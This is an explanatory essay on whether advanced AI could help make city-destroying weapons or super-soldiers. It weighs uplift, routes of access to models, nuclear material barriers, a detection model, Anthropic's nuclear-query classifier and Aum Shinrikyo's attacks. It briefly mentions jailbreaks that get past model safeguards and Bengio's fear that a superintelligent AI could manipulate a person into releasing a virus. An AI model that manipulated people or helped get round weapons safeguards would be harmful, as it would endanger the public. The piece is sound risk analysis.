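# Could superhuman AI be used to make super-soldiers or weapons that destroy a city, and who could get access to it?

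## What the question means and what a weapon requires

Very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could help people make weapons and help armies alter their soldiers' bodies and minds. Governments, AI companies and arms-control researchers have argued about this mostly in relation to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The same argument applies to nuclear and chemical weapons, and to autonomous weapons, which find and strike targets without a person choosing each one. It also applies to *super-soldiers*, whose physical or mental abilities exceed the normal human range because of drugs, devices, implants or genetic change. Much of the technology is *dual-use*, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. A program that helps a chemist design a medicine may also help design a poison.

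Twentieth-century science gave states weapons of mass destruction, and treaties and norms of restraint developed over decades. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a problem profile from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could compress decades of research into a few years and so produce new weapons faster than institutions can adapt. The charity worries most about engineered pathogens. In a 2023 survey it cites, 73% of the AI researchers asked had substantial or extreme concern that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. That figure measures little more than concern, since the people who ran the survey conceded that they could not tell whether respondents thought the outcome was likely or only that it would be disastrous if it happened.

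### Three questions in one

The question has three parts: what AI could help someone make, who could obtain an AI that gives such help, and who could then act on it. It is easy to have access without the ability to act, or the reverse. A student with a paid account may get an excellent explanation of nuclear fission and still have no way to obtain uranium. A state weapons laboratory that has the uranium and the physicists may not be permitted to use the best American model.

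People who seem to disagree about the danger are often answering different questions. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, an essay in a Brookings Institution collection by American and Chinese writers, says that abilities once confined to sophisticated militaries may now be available to small non-expert groups or even individuals. (A *non-state actor* is an armed group, cell, company or individual that does not act for a government.) 80,000 Hours thinks terrorists or rogue states are less likely to have AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and governments such as those of the US and China seem most likely to control it. Chan is writing about models on sale today and 80,000 Hours about future ones, so both could be right. Neither establishes who could act on an AI's help. Chan's small groups are hypothetical, and his essay says rather little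 about whether a group could carry out a procedure that a model can explain.

### What counts as superhuman

*Superhuman AI* outperforms the best human experts. A *narrow* superhuman system outperforms them in one field. The nearest familiar example is AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A *general* superhuman system would outperform them in nearly all intellectual work, and there is no public evidence that anyone has built one.

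The models that most people use fit neither description well. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and "general-purpose" means only that it can attempt many kinds of task. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of such models "jagged" because a model may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

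In early December 2026, frontier models beat experts most clearly on hard questions with checkable answers. OpenAI's September announcement of its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the independent testing group SecureBio, reports that the next version scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, where the expert baseline was 21.6%. In computer security, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that both models broke through a defended, simulated network in every completed run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* claims that the models match or beat specialised biology models on most protein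 tasks but are clearly weak at predicting a complete protein structure. Models do much worse on long professional jobs. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, a commercial newsletter, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) gave models 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and law. The best model scored 19.3%, though safety refusals lowered its score somewhat. Older models also trailed experts badly in research work. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that the best system scored 38.8% on one test built on scientific papers, where PhD-level experts scored 83.5%. AI had not taken over its own development either. Inc. Russia (2026), summarising a letter from AISI to the British prime minister, reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August, under human supervision, and that Anthropic had recorded no fully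 autonomous development of a new model.

Some of these comparisons favor the models. SecureBio compares them with a median expert, which is a lower bar than the best one, and leaves out questions that a model refused. Both SecureBio's virology score and AISI's network result come from versions with safeguards switched off. (*Safeguards* are the training, filters, monitoring and account checks that should stop a model from giving harmful help.) The results therefore measure what a model can do, which is the right test of what AI could help to make, but they are a poor guide to the help a stranger with an ordinary account would get.

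### How large is a city-scale weapon?

A *city-scale weapon* is a weapon or attack that could kill a large share of a city's people or make the city unliveable. Hiroshima is a rough yardstick. American estimates from the years after the war put the dead at around 70,000. A reassessment led by Japanese scientists in the 1970s put deaths by the end of 1945 at about 140,000. Estimates of how many people were in the city when the bomb fell range from about 250,000 to 350,000, so it killed roughly a quarter to two-fifths of them.

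That standard rules out nearly every terrorist attack on record, and almost certainly every cyberattack so far. 80,000 Hours judges that even the worst cyberattack would fall far short of threatening humanity as a whole. It expects the gravest danger from cyberweapons to come from what an intruder might reach, such as nuclear arsenals or the information needed for a bioweapon. The judgement is less certain for a single city, because a long failure of power and water could kill many people, but the attacker would have to keep repair crews from restoring service for weeks. A contagious pathogen fits the standard awkwardly because its deaths would not stop at the city limits.

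### The steps to a weapon

Whatever the weapon, someone has to want it, know how to make it, get the materials, produce it, deliver it and escape detection long enough to finish. Failure at any of these steps usually ends the attempt.

A group must also have the *intent* to kill on this scale, and must keep it through years of expense and failure. AI might conceivably affect even intent. Michael O'Hanlon, in a reply to Chan, mentions the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's fear that a superintelligent system could manipulate a person into releasing a lethal virus.

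*Knowledge* includes what textbooks contain and *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. SecureBio's virology test aims to measure this practical skill, so high scores suggest that a model can explain some of what experts usually teach at the bench. A written test cannot measure the further skill of noticing in person that a culture looks wrong.

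*Materials* may be enriched uranium, a controlled chemical or a sample of a pathogen, and some are much harder to get than others. *Production* turns them into working weapons in sufficient quantity. AI's help often ends before production begins. OpenAI reports that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to their targets in laboratory tests. But the company ran those tests with a partner, Onava, and specialised models helped supply sequences and choose the candidates.

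*Delivery* gets less attention than it deserves. Chan calls the dispersal of pathogens a key bottleneck for bioweapons and thinks AI might ease it. *Concealment* continues through all the other steps. O'Hanlon points out that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes traditional arms control easier, so an inspector who could spot a uranium plant might miss a laboratory.

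A super-soldier programme needs people to experiment on, and enough time to learn whether a drug or implant that helps in the first month causes harm years later. Unlike a weapon that destroys a city, it does not need a way to reach victims.

AISI's network test shows that a model can do very well on a test that covers only some steps of an attack. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and an older model in none. But a setup error had started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login credentials. A real attacker would also have to get in from outside and avoid or outpace a security team watching for intruders. The test is therefore strong evidence about moving through a defended network, but much weaker evidence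 about carrying out a whole attack.

### Uplift

*Uplift* is how much AI improves an actor's chance or speed of success compared with the other tools available, such as a search engine. Chan defines "malicious uplift" as the amplification of harmful capabilities for non-state actors, but doesn't specify a baseline. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues use a stricter definition in a paper quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. They say a model uplifts beginners if it enables them to do better than they would with internet resources alone.

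On the stricter definition, a high test score does not measure uplift. A model that knows more virology than most virologists may add nothing for a virologist who already knows the relevant part, or for a beginner who cannot use the answer. To measure uplift, researchers have to give the same task to people with and without AI and compare the results, as a 2025 laboratory trial did. Such evidence is slow to gather, and companies have had to decide without it. Bengio and colleagues note that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. That uncertainty is a sensible reason for caution, but it does not show that the models provide such help.

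Uplift from AI may bring a beginner closer to what experts can already do, or it may take experts beyond what anyone can do now, perhaps to weapons nobody has invented yet. 80,000 Hours considers design tools for enhancing a pathogen useful mainly to sophisticated actors. A safeguard that keeps beginners out does little to stop a government's own scientists.

### A worked example with invented numbers

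Suppose that a group already intends an attack and must complete four steps. If the chances at each step are independent, the chance of success is their product:

chance of success = knowledge × materials × production × delivery

The numbers in the table are invented. The group has a 1 in 2 chance of getting what it needs in the "easy materials" case and a 1 in 10,000 chance in the "scarce materials" case.

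| Step | Easy materials, no AI | Easy materials, with AI | Scarce materials, no AI | Scarce materials, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Materials | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Production | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Delivery | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Success** | **1 in 1,000** | **1 in 100** | **1 in 5,000,000** | **1 in 500,000** |

AI multiplies the group's odds of success by ten in both cases, fivefold through knowledge and twofold through production. If the materials are easy to get, this turns a remote danger into one that a government would plan for. If they are scarce, the group is still almost certain to fail. Even an AI that guaranteed success in knowledge, production and delivery could not raise the group's overall chance above 1 in 10,000 while the materials stayed out of reach.

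The calculation's most serious simplification is that it treats the steps as independent. In practice, the groups with the knowledge tend to be the groups with the equipment. In the extreme case, the tenth of groups that have the knowledge are exactly the tenth that can produce the weapon. Knowledge and production then count as a single step with a probability of 0.1, and the chance of success with easy materials is already 1 in 100 before AI. If AI raises knowledge to 0.5 and production to 0.2 as before, and every group that can produce the weapon also has the knowledge, the chance becomes 1 in 50. AI has then doubled the chance instead of multiplying it by ten, because most of the groups that gained knowledge still cannot produce anything. A careful estimate would use the probability of each step given that the group has managed the earlier ones, but nobody has good figures for that.

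AI may also help at several steps at once, including obtaining the scarce material, the step whose difficulty looks fixed. It might suggest a method that needs less of the material, or help a thief break into the place that holds it. The table also omits the need for concealment, and more effort at any step gives the police more chances to notice.

The risk also depends on how many groups try. If 20 groups each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%. At 1 in 100 each, it is about 18%. If 100 groups try because success is easier, it reaches about 63%. If materials are scarce, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is only about 1 in 5,000, even with AI.

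Because the factors multiply, defenders can also halve the result by halving any one of them. According to Hindustan Times, the research organisation RAND holds that no single safeguard can stop an actor from trying to develop weapons with AI. RAND recommends layers of safeguards, only some of which act on the AI itself: restrictions on access, screening of precursor materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response.

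### Who might try, and how they could reach the AI

*States* can have money, laboratories, secrecy laws and legal access to materials, so AI would most likely help them by speeding up their work or suggesting a design their own experts would have missed. *Contractors* do much of the practical work for states and may use commercial AI to do it. *Organised groups* can have funds, territory and years to work, but they must hide. *Small cells* hide more easily but have fewer skills among them. An *individual* has to manage every step alone, so patient, expert help from an AI might matter most to individuals, but they are also the least able to turn advice into a weapon.

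*Company insiders* belong on the list because they can use new models before the public can. AISI warns in a letter, as summarized by Inc. Russia, that AI companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and that some models may never reach the market. An employee might use an unreleased model or help someone else take it. The categories also overlap. Qi Haotian, in another reply to Chan, observes that companies, researchers and individual developers often sit between state regulation and non-state use, and that the worst risks come from combinations of factors, such as AI design tools, weak laboratory oversight and materials that cross borders.

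These actors can get access to a capable model in seven ways, which differ mainly in how much control the developer keeps. That control depends largely on who holds the *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer.

| Route | Who can use it | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Almost anyone who can pay | Refuse requests, watch for misuse, close the account |
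| Vetted access | Users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Monitor and withdraw access, while refusing less |
| Government contract | Agencies and their contractors | Whatever the contract and the law allow |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Almost nothing after the download |
| Copying by *distillation*, which trains one model on another's outputs | Rivals with engineers and many queries | Spot and block the copying while it happens |
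| Theft of weights | Spies, criminals, insiders | Almost nothing once the thief has the file |
| Building one's own | The few companies and states with enough computing power | Nothing, unless the builder is the developer |

A company can sell a model to the public but let only vetted users use some of its abilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes OpenAI selling GPT-5.5 to the public with instructions to refuse worrying cyber requests, while answering them for users it had vetted. These restrictions can also change. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI put models on open sale two weeks after limiting comparable cyber abilities to approved security teams. The public versions came with safeguards. OpenAI's own safety document, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates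 the new models Critical for cyber abilities and High for biology and chemistry, and says the company applied its strongest safeguards yet. The difference between ordinary and vetted access then depends mostly on whether those safeguards hold. A *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets past them, would remove that difference.

Nationality can matter more than wealth or scientific skill for access to the most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the UK's AISI wrote in September 2026 that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. That excluded even the UK, a close US ally with its own nuclear weapons. By October the institute was testing other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Open-weight models aren't restricted this way. Anyone with suitable computers could download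 GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open-weight models that AISI found performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

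## Nuclear weapons: the Nth Country Experiment

Nuclear weapons come closest to the "scarce materials" case in the worked example, where even a group with perfect knowledge almost certainly fails. Much of the evidence that the knowledge is easier to get than the materials comes from an experiment an American weapons laboratory ran in the 1960s.

France became the fourth country with a nuclear bomb in 1960, and American analysts began to write about the "Nth country", meaning whichever came next. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, asked whether a few capable physicists who were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could design one using only unclassified technology.

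### Three physicists and the open literature

Most public knowledge of the project comes from government records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University. Two physicists who had just earned their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, started work in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists' task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that a small country could build in small numbers. They could read only open publications, though the laboratory gave them unclassified computing and technical help.

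A committee of laboratory staff followed the work but communicated with the physicists only in writing, because the managers feared that an expert's raised eyebrows might reveal whether an idea was right. They evidently believed that weapons designers pass on a good deal of tacit knowledge without meaning to.

The laboratory expected the project to last a year. It took nearly three years and about three person-years of work. In April 1967 the design went through a "hypothetical test", in which nobody built or exploded anything. Dobson and Selden then briefed officials at the CIA, the State Department and other agencies, still without knowing whether their bomb would have worked. After their final briefing at Livermore, the weapons designer James Frank told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". He said the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as the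 one at Hiroshima.

Frank had spent years designing real warheads, so his verdict deserves weight. But outsiders cannot check his reasons, because government reviewers removed the report's main conclusions before releasing it. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. These three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and worked at a weapons laboratory with a good library. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project's scientists did not.

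On the other hand, the physicists chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it interested them more. They admitted that the easier one would have given them a design "much sooner". Two reviewers at the time pointed out that a government might care more about quick results than an interesting problem. A country in a hurry might therefore have needed less than three years.

The experiment ended with a design, and nobody made plutonium, built a weapon or tried to hide a factory from foreign intelligence. An appendix to the report estimated the cost of the remaining work and listed plutonium production as the major expense. The reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build, and running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. Both sums would be roughly ten times as large in today's money.

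### Why the material needs a factory

A nuclear explosion requires *fissile material*, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the *isotope*, or variety of the element, that a bomb needs. Uranium's isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant usually has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass, repeating the same small step many times. Plutonium barely exists in nature. Reactors create it inside uranium fuel, and the used fuel is so radioactive that workers have to extract the plutonium by remote control from behind thick shielding.

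With both routes, a state would have to conceal buildings, supply chains and a large staff. Commercial enrichment is on an even larger scale. BIC Magazine's *U.S. Department of Energy awards $2.7 billion to restore American uranium enrichment* reports that three companies will share that sum over ten years. But their plants are meant to help fuel 94 power reactors, so the Livermore estimate is a better guide to the smallest programme that would produce a few weapons a year.

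Nuclear inspectors also use the word "safeguards", but for measures unrelated to AI models. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) defines the purpose of nuclear safeguards as deterring the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting misuse of material or technology early. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian sites. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit these sites, seal equipment, install cameras and check operating records. Some states use spy satellites and electronic eavesdropping to look for undeclared sites.

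*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains why this effort concentrates on material. Enrichment and plutonium extraction require large plants or release detectable traces, but a team can do the final work on a weapon in a small laboratory. If AI helps with weapon design, it therefore helps at the stage that is already hardest for outsiders to detect.

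Secret nuclear work has sometimes escaped detection. Inspectors largely overlooked a big secret programme in Iraq until 1991, after which the IAEA gained broader inspection rights in countries that consent to them. Iran's undeclared facilities came to light in 2002, and in 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had been hiding. These are only the known cases, so there may be others.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Control of fissile material is only part of the reason, because many countries chose not to try to build them. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced states that know how to produce the material but have not built a bomb. Still, control of material has probably delayed others more than secrecy about design. Three beginners worked out a design in under three years despite the secrecy, but no non-state actor is known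 to have made fissile material.

### The *Progressive* case

The US Atomic Energy Act nevertheless makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born classified". The Livermore physicists received high-level security clearances at the outset because the law would treat their own ideas as secrets.

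In 1979 the government tried to enforce this rule against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin that planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced his account together from open publications, interviews and factory tours. The government sued, and in March a federal judge blocked publication. He reasoned that wrongly restricting the press would do less harm than wrongly allowing an article that might contribute to a nuclear war.

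A researcher working for the defence then found reports containing similar information on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, because officials had declassified them by mistake. In September a local newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case within days, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. Because the case ended there, no higher court decided whether the government could constitutionally suppress ideas that a private citizen had worked out alone.

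A court order against a known publisher doesn't stop other people from reaching the same conclusion from the same library. Because of the lawsuit, readers around the world also learned that Morland was at least partly right. Even so, there is no public evidence that his article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, which requires far more than an explanation of how one works. The Livermore physicists had seen no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test explosion.

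Keeping designs secret is still worthwhile because it has few drawbacks and slows attackers down. The National Security Archive complains that reviewers probably withheld too much of the Livermore record, but it agrees that design information deserves special protection. AI makes that protection harder to enforce. The born-classified rule would presumably cover a weapon design written by a model, but a model can answer one person in private, so officials may have no article to notice and no publisher to sue.

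### A group without material and a state with an industry

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Selden worried that terrorists might manage what he had done. He thought it possible for a group that was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources". AI might supply part of the expertise, but not the resources. Even if a model had cut the physicists' three years of design work to three weeks, a terrorist group with their design would still have had to buy or steal the nuclear material. Guards and accurate stock records at nuclear sites are therefore more important against terrorists than any restriction on chatbots' answers about physics.

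A state with reactors or enrichment plants starts from a much better position because it has engineers who can check an AI's suggestions and equipment on which to try them. World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026) describes a $60 million American project, led by the Idaho National Laboratory, to use AI to speed up the deployment of civilian nuclear energy. The award shows only that the government expects AI to save time, but if it does, a weapons programme could use some of the same help with its own reactors.

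Nuclear-armed states can also get AI with the developer's consent. In early 2025, OpenAI agreed to give about 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories access to its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. The planned uses included reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials.

North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, long before chatbots were useful, so a determined state does not need AI. But AI might help such a state build a bomb faster or keep the work hidden. Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between three strategies. A state can *hedge* by building up civilian technology while putting off a decision about weapons, *hide* a weapons programme, or *sprint* openly for a bomb. AI could make hiding more attractive by reducing the number of specialists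 needed, which leaves fewer people who might talk. Computer simulation can replace some visible tests, and a state that makes parts at home can avoid foreign suppliers who may report the sale.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts that AI will help so readily. Complex technology and weak institutions slowed earlier nuclear programmes, and he suggests that states may struggle to absorb new tools. Allison and Herzog answer that general-purpose AI is already in everyday commercial use, so most states will have people who know how to use it. They point to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military drone force. The comparison works better for design than for production, because hobby drones were already close to usable weapons, while running an enrichment plant requires skills far beyond using a chatbot.

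### Hiding against finding

AI can also help detect secret nuclear weapons programs. Analysts use it to search satellite images and to find suspicious purchases in trade records. The body that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. But progress is uneven. States disguise their nuclear sites, which makes fully automatic detection difficult, and inspection agencies may wait years for governments to approve a promising tool.

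Allison and Herzog model this contest with two scores, *P* for the ability to hide a programme and *D* for the ability to detect one:

hiders' advantage = P − D

The model starts today with the hiders' score, *P*, at 20 and the detectors' score, *D*, at 50. Commercial AI then raises the hiders' score along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The detectors' score rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis. The model assumes an average of one secret weapons attempt every 20 years. Detectors always have at least a 10% chance of finding a programme, however far ahead the hiders get.

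Under the equation linking the scores to detection, detectors find about 98% of programmes when they lead by 10 points but only about 12% when they trail by 10. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how long the hiders lead. Each year of lead adds about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 undetected programmes. If AI progress is slow, the hiders take the lead after about 6.3 years and keep it for the remaining 3.7 years of the decade. That gives about 3.7 × 0.045 = 0.17 undetected programmes, which matches the full simulation. The chance of at least one undetected programme is then 1 − e^(−0.17), or about 16%.

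The table gives that chance for three speeds of AI progress. "Early investment" means three much larger improvements in detection, in years 1, 3 and 6. In the last two columns, up to four times as many states try once they think they can avoid being caught.

| Hiders' score first doubles in | Hiders lead after | Usual detection | Early investment | Usual detection, more attempts | Early investment, more attempts |
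|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 4.4 years | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early spending on detection works very well if AI improves slowly. If AI improves at the fastest rate, that spending hardly helps unless more states are tempted to try to build a bomb. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments facing the fastest improvement would gain more from restricting the technology or giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

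The paper rightly presents its model as an aid to thought rather than a forecast. The value of 20 for the ability to hide a nuclear programme does not come from any measurement. The seven-month doubling time comes from progress on AI tasks in general, and an AI system that gets twice as good at programming may not make a reactor any easier to conceal. The paper also makes a doubtful policy claim, that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk when AI grows fastest. Its own equation implies a cut of only about 6%.

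The ceiling on the hiders' score matters more than any of this. Allison and Herzog include it because production capacity and physics limit even a brilliant designer, but they set it at 120, about twice what detectors reach through ordinary upgrades. If the true ceiling, which the model cannot determine, were below 50, the hiders would never take the lead, however quickly AI improved.

### A filter for nuclear questions

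AI companies can at least try to make their models refuse to help design nuclear weapons. In April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models could be made to reveal information that could help someone develop one. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

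A filter followed in August 2025. Anthropic describes it as a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Because the NNSA could not share its secrets, it wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so it tested the filter on invented ones, just over 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

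The filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that it labelled the other 5.2% benign. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. These rates imply that about three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful and only about 80 were harmless. A filter with a true false-alarm rate of 3% could label 80 harmless prompts without a mistake.

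That uncertainty matters because very few real conversations are dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations are harmful and that the filter wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 harmful conversations and flag about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. The filter did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East had prompted many innocent questions about nuclear weapons, and the filter flagged some of them. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the filter worked well on real traffic but gives no error rate for that traffic.

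A 5% miss rate is less alarming for a filter that alerts staff than for one that only blocks answers. If each miss were independent, someone who asked 13 harmful questions would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the filter, but would almost certainly set it off at least once. Anthropic could then review the whole account. The filter doesn't cover open-weight models or models from companies that have not adopted it.

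The August 2025 figures appear to be the latest public measurements of the filter. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) lists tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misaligned behaviour. There is still little public evidence of how much the newest models could help with nuclear weapons.

### Could AI weaken the material barrier?

The case for thinking so is that AI could improve the factory, and Livermore's experiment offers no reassurance about that. Enrichment has already become much easier to hide. The first American plants occupied some of the largest buildings in the world, and later centrifuge plants did the same work with a small fraction of the electricity. Human engineers made those improvements and are still looking for better methods. BIC Magazine reports a further $28 million from the Department of Energy for a company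 developing laser enrichment. An AI that outperformed the best engineers might find a process that fits inside an ordinary industrial building. If it also helped a state make the parts at home, satellites and export controls could both fail to reveal the plant.

A process for making bomb material is only a design until somebody builds the plant. That means obtaining uranium, building prototypes, working out why those fail, and running the finished plant until it has produced enough material for a bomb. Each step takes time and gives other people a chance to notice. Dobson and Selden produced a bomb design detailed enough for a machine shop to build from, but it brought them no closer to having any plutonium.

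That reply is convincing for terrorist groups. It is weaker for a state that already has uranium, laboratories and experienced engineers, because such a state can build the prototypes and may need only a modest improvement to make a hidden plant feasible. A small group would need a process so simple that it required almost no industry. If an AI found one, the main barrier to a bomb would be knowing how the process works, and governments would have to rely on the kind of secrecy that broke down in 1979.

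## Chemical and biological terrorism: Aum Shinrikyo

Chemical and biological weapons don't require uranium or an enrichment plant, so they come closer to the "easy materials" case in the worked example. Few non-state groups have tried harder to make them than Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The sect had money, land and trained scientists, and the police paid it little attention for years. It hoped to hasten the end of the world, but its two sarin attacks killed 21 or 22 people, depending on the count.

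Much of what outsiders know about the weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed former leaders of the sect, several of them on death row. Prison visits lasted an hour at most, the team could not record them, and Seiichi Endo, the head of the biological programme, refused to talk. The team wrote in the first edition, in 2011, that the sect's factory had produced small amounts of sarin, but withdrew the claim in the second. Japan executed Endo and three of the main witnesses in 2018, so the record is unlikely to improve much.

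### A sect with its own scientists

Aum began in 1984 as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could prevent a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Members who became monks or nuns gave the sect everything they owned. In 1989 the Tokyo government recognised Aum as a religious corporation, which gave it tax advantages and legal protection from state interference.

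Several recruits had useful scientific or medical training. Hideo Murai, who oversaw much of the weapons work, had studied physics. Endo had done doctoral research on viruses, Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a physician.

The sect killed people before it had any chemical or biological weapons. In 1989 members strangled a follower who wanted to leave, then murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In February 1990 Asahara and 24 other members ran for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara won 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes. He concluded that the public was not worth saving and ordered his aides to obtain the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, a powerful poison.

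### The attacks

In 1990 the sect produced about 450 tonnes of liquid that should have contained the toxin. Members released it 20 to 40 times, at targets that included the parliament, the Imperial Palace and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but did not fall ill. In 1992 Endo turned to anthrax, and the sect began releasing it the following year. He had a harmless strain that vets use in vaccines. He told colleagues that he had made it lethal, but scientists who later analysed surviving samples found that it was still harmless.

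The chemical programme did better. Tsuchiya taught himself from published papers and made a small amount of sarin within weeks. Murai then told him to make 70 tonnes. The sect built a factory, which the United Nations later valued at $30 million, and about 100 members worked on it. The factory never produced finished sarin, so all the sarin Aum used came from laboratories.

On 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in Matsumoto near the homes of judges who were about to rule in a case involving the sect. The judges survived, but eight other people died, one of them in 2008. Danzig and colleagues report 200 injured, though other counts exceed 500.

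The Tokyo attack hit subway trains near police headquarters during the morning rush hour on 20 March 1995. Danzig and colleagues count 13 dead and 6,252 injured. CFR's *Aum Shinrikyo* uses an earlier American government figure of 12 dead, and a later death brought the total to 14. Most of those counted as injured are people who sought compensation. Probably a few hundred suffered serious physical harm, and some survivors still had memory problems more than seven years later.

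Neither attack came close to destroying a city, but the sect was capable of a deadlier attack than the one it carried out in Tokyo. It had destroyed its stock of sarin in January because it feared a police raid. The sarin it used in the subway was a rushed replacement, about half as pure as the sarin it used in Matsumoto. Danzig and colleagues believe that purer sarin, or a better way of spreading the rushed batch, would have killed many more people.

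### Why so little worked

Making biological weapons required more tacit knowledge than making chemical ones. Danzig and colleagues argue that a chemist with ordinary training can learn to make a chemical weapon mostly by reading, but that growing a dangerous organism and keeping it potent takes practice, like a sport or a foreign language. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said, as quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Endo was trained in virology and seems to have known bacteria mainly from books.

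Aum's chemical and biological programmes had the same leader, funds, and habits of secrecy and haste, yet only the chemical one produced a working weapon, so bad organisation cannot fully explain the biological failure. Tsuchiya was also much better at his job than Endo, which complicates the comparison. Danzig and colleagues accept that this mattered but give more weight to the differences between chemical and biological work.

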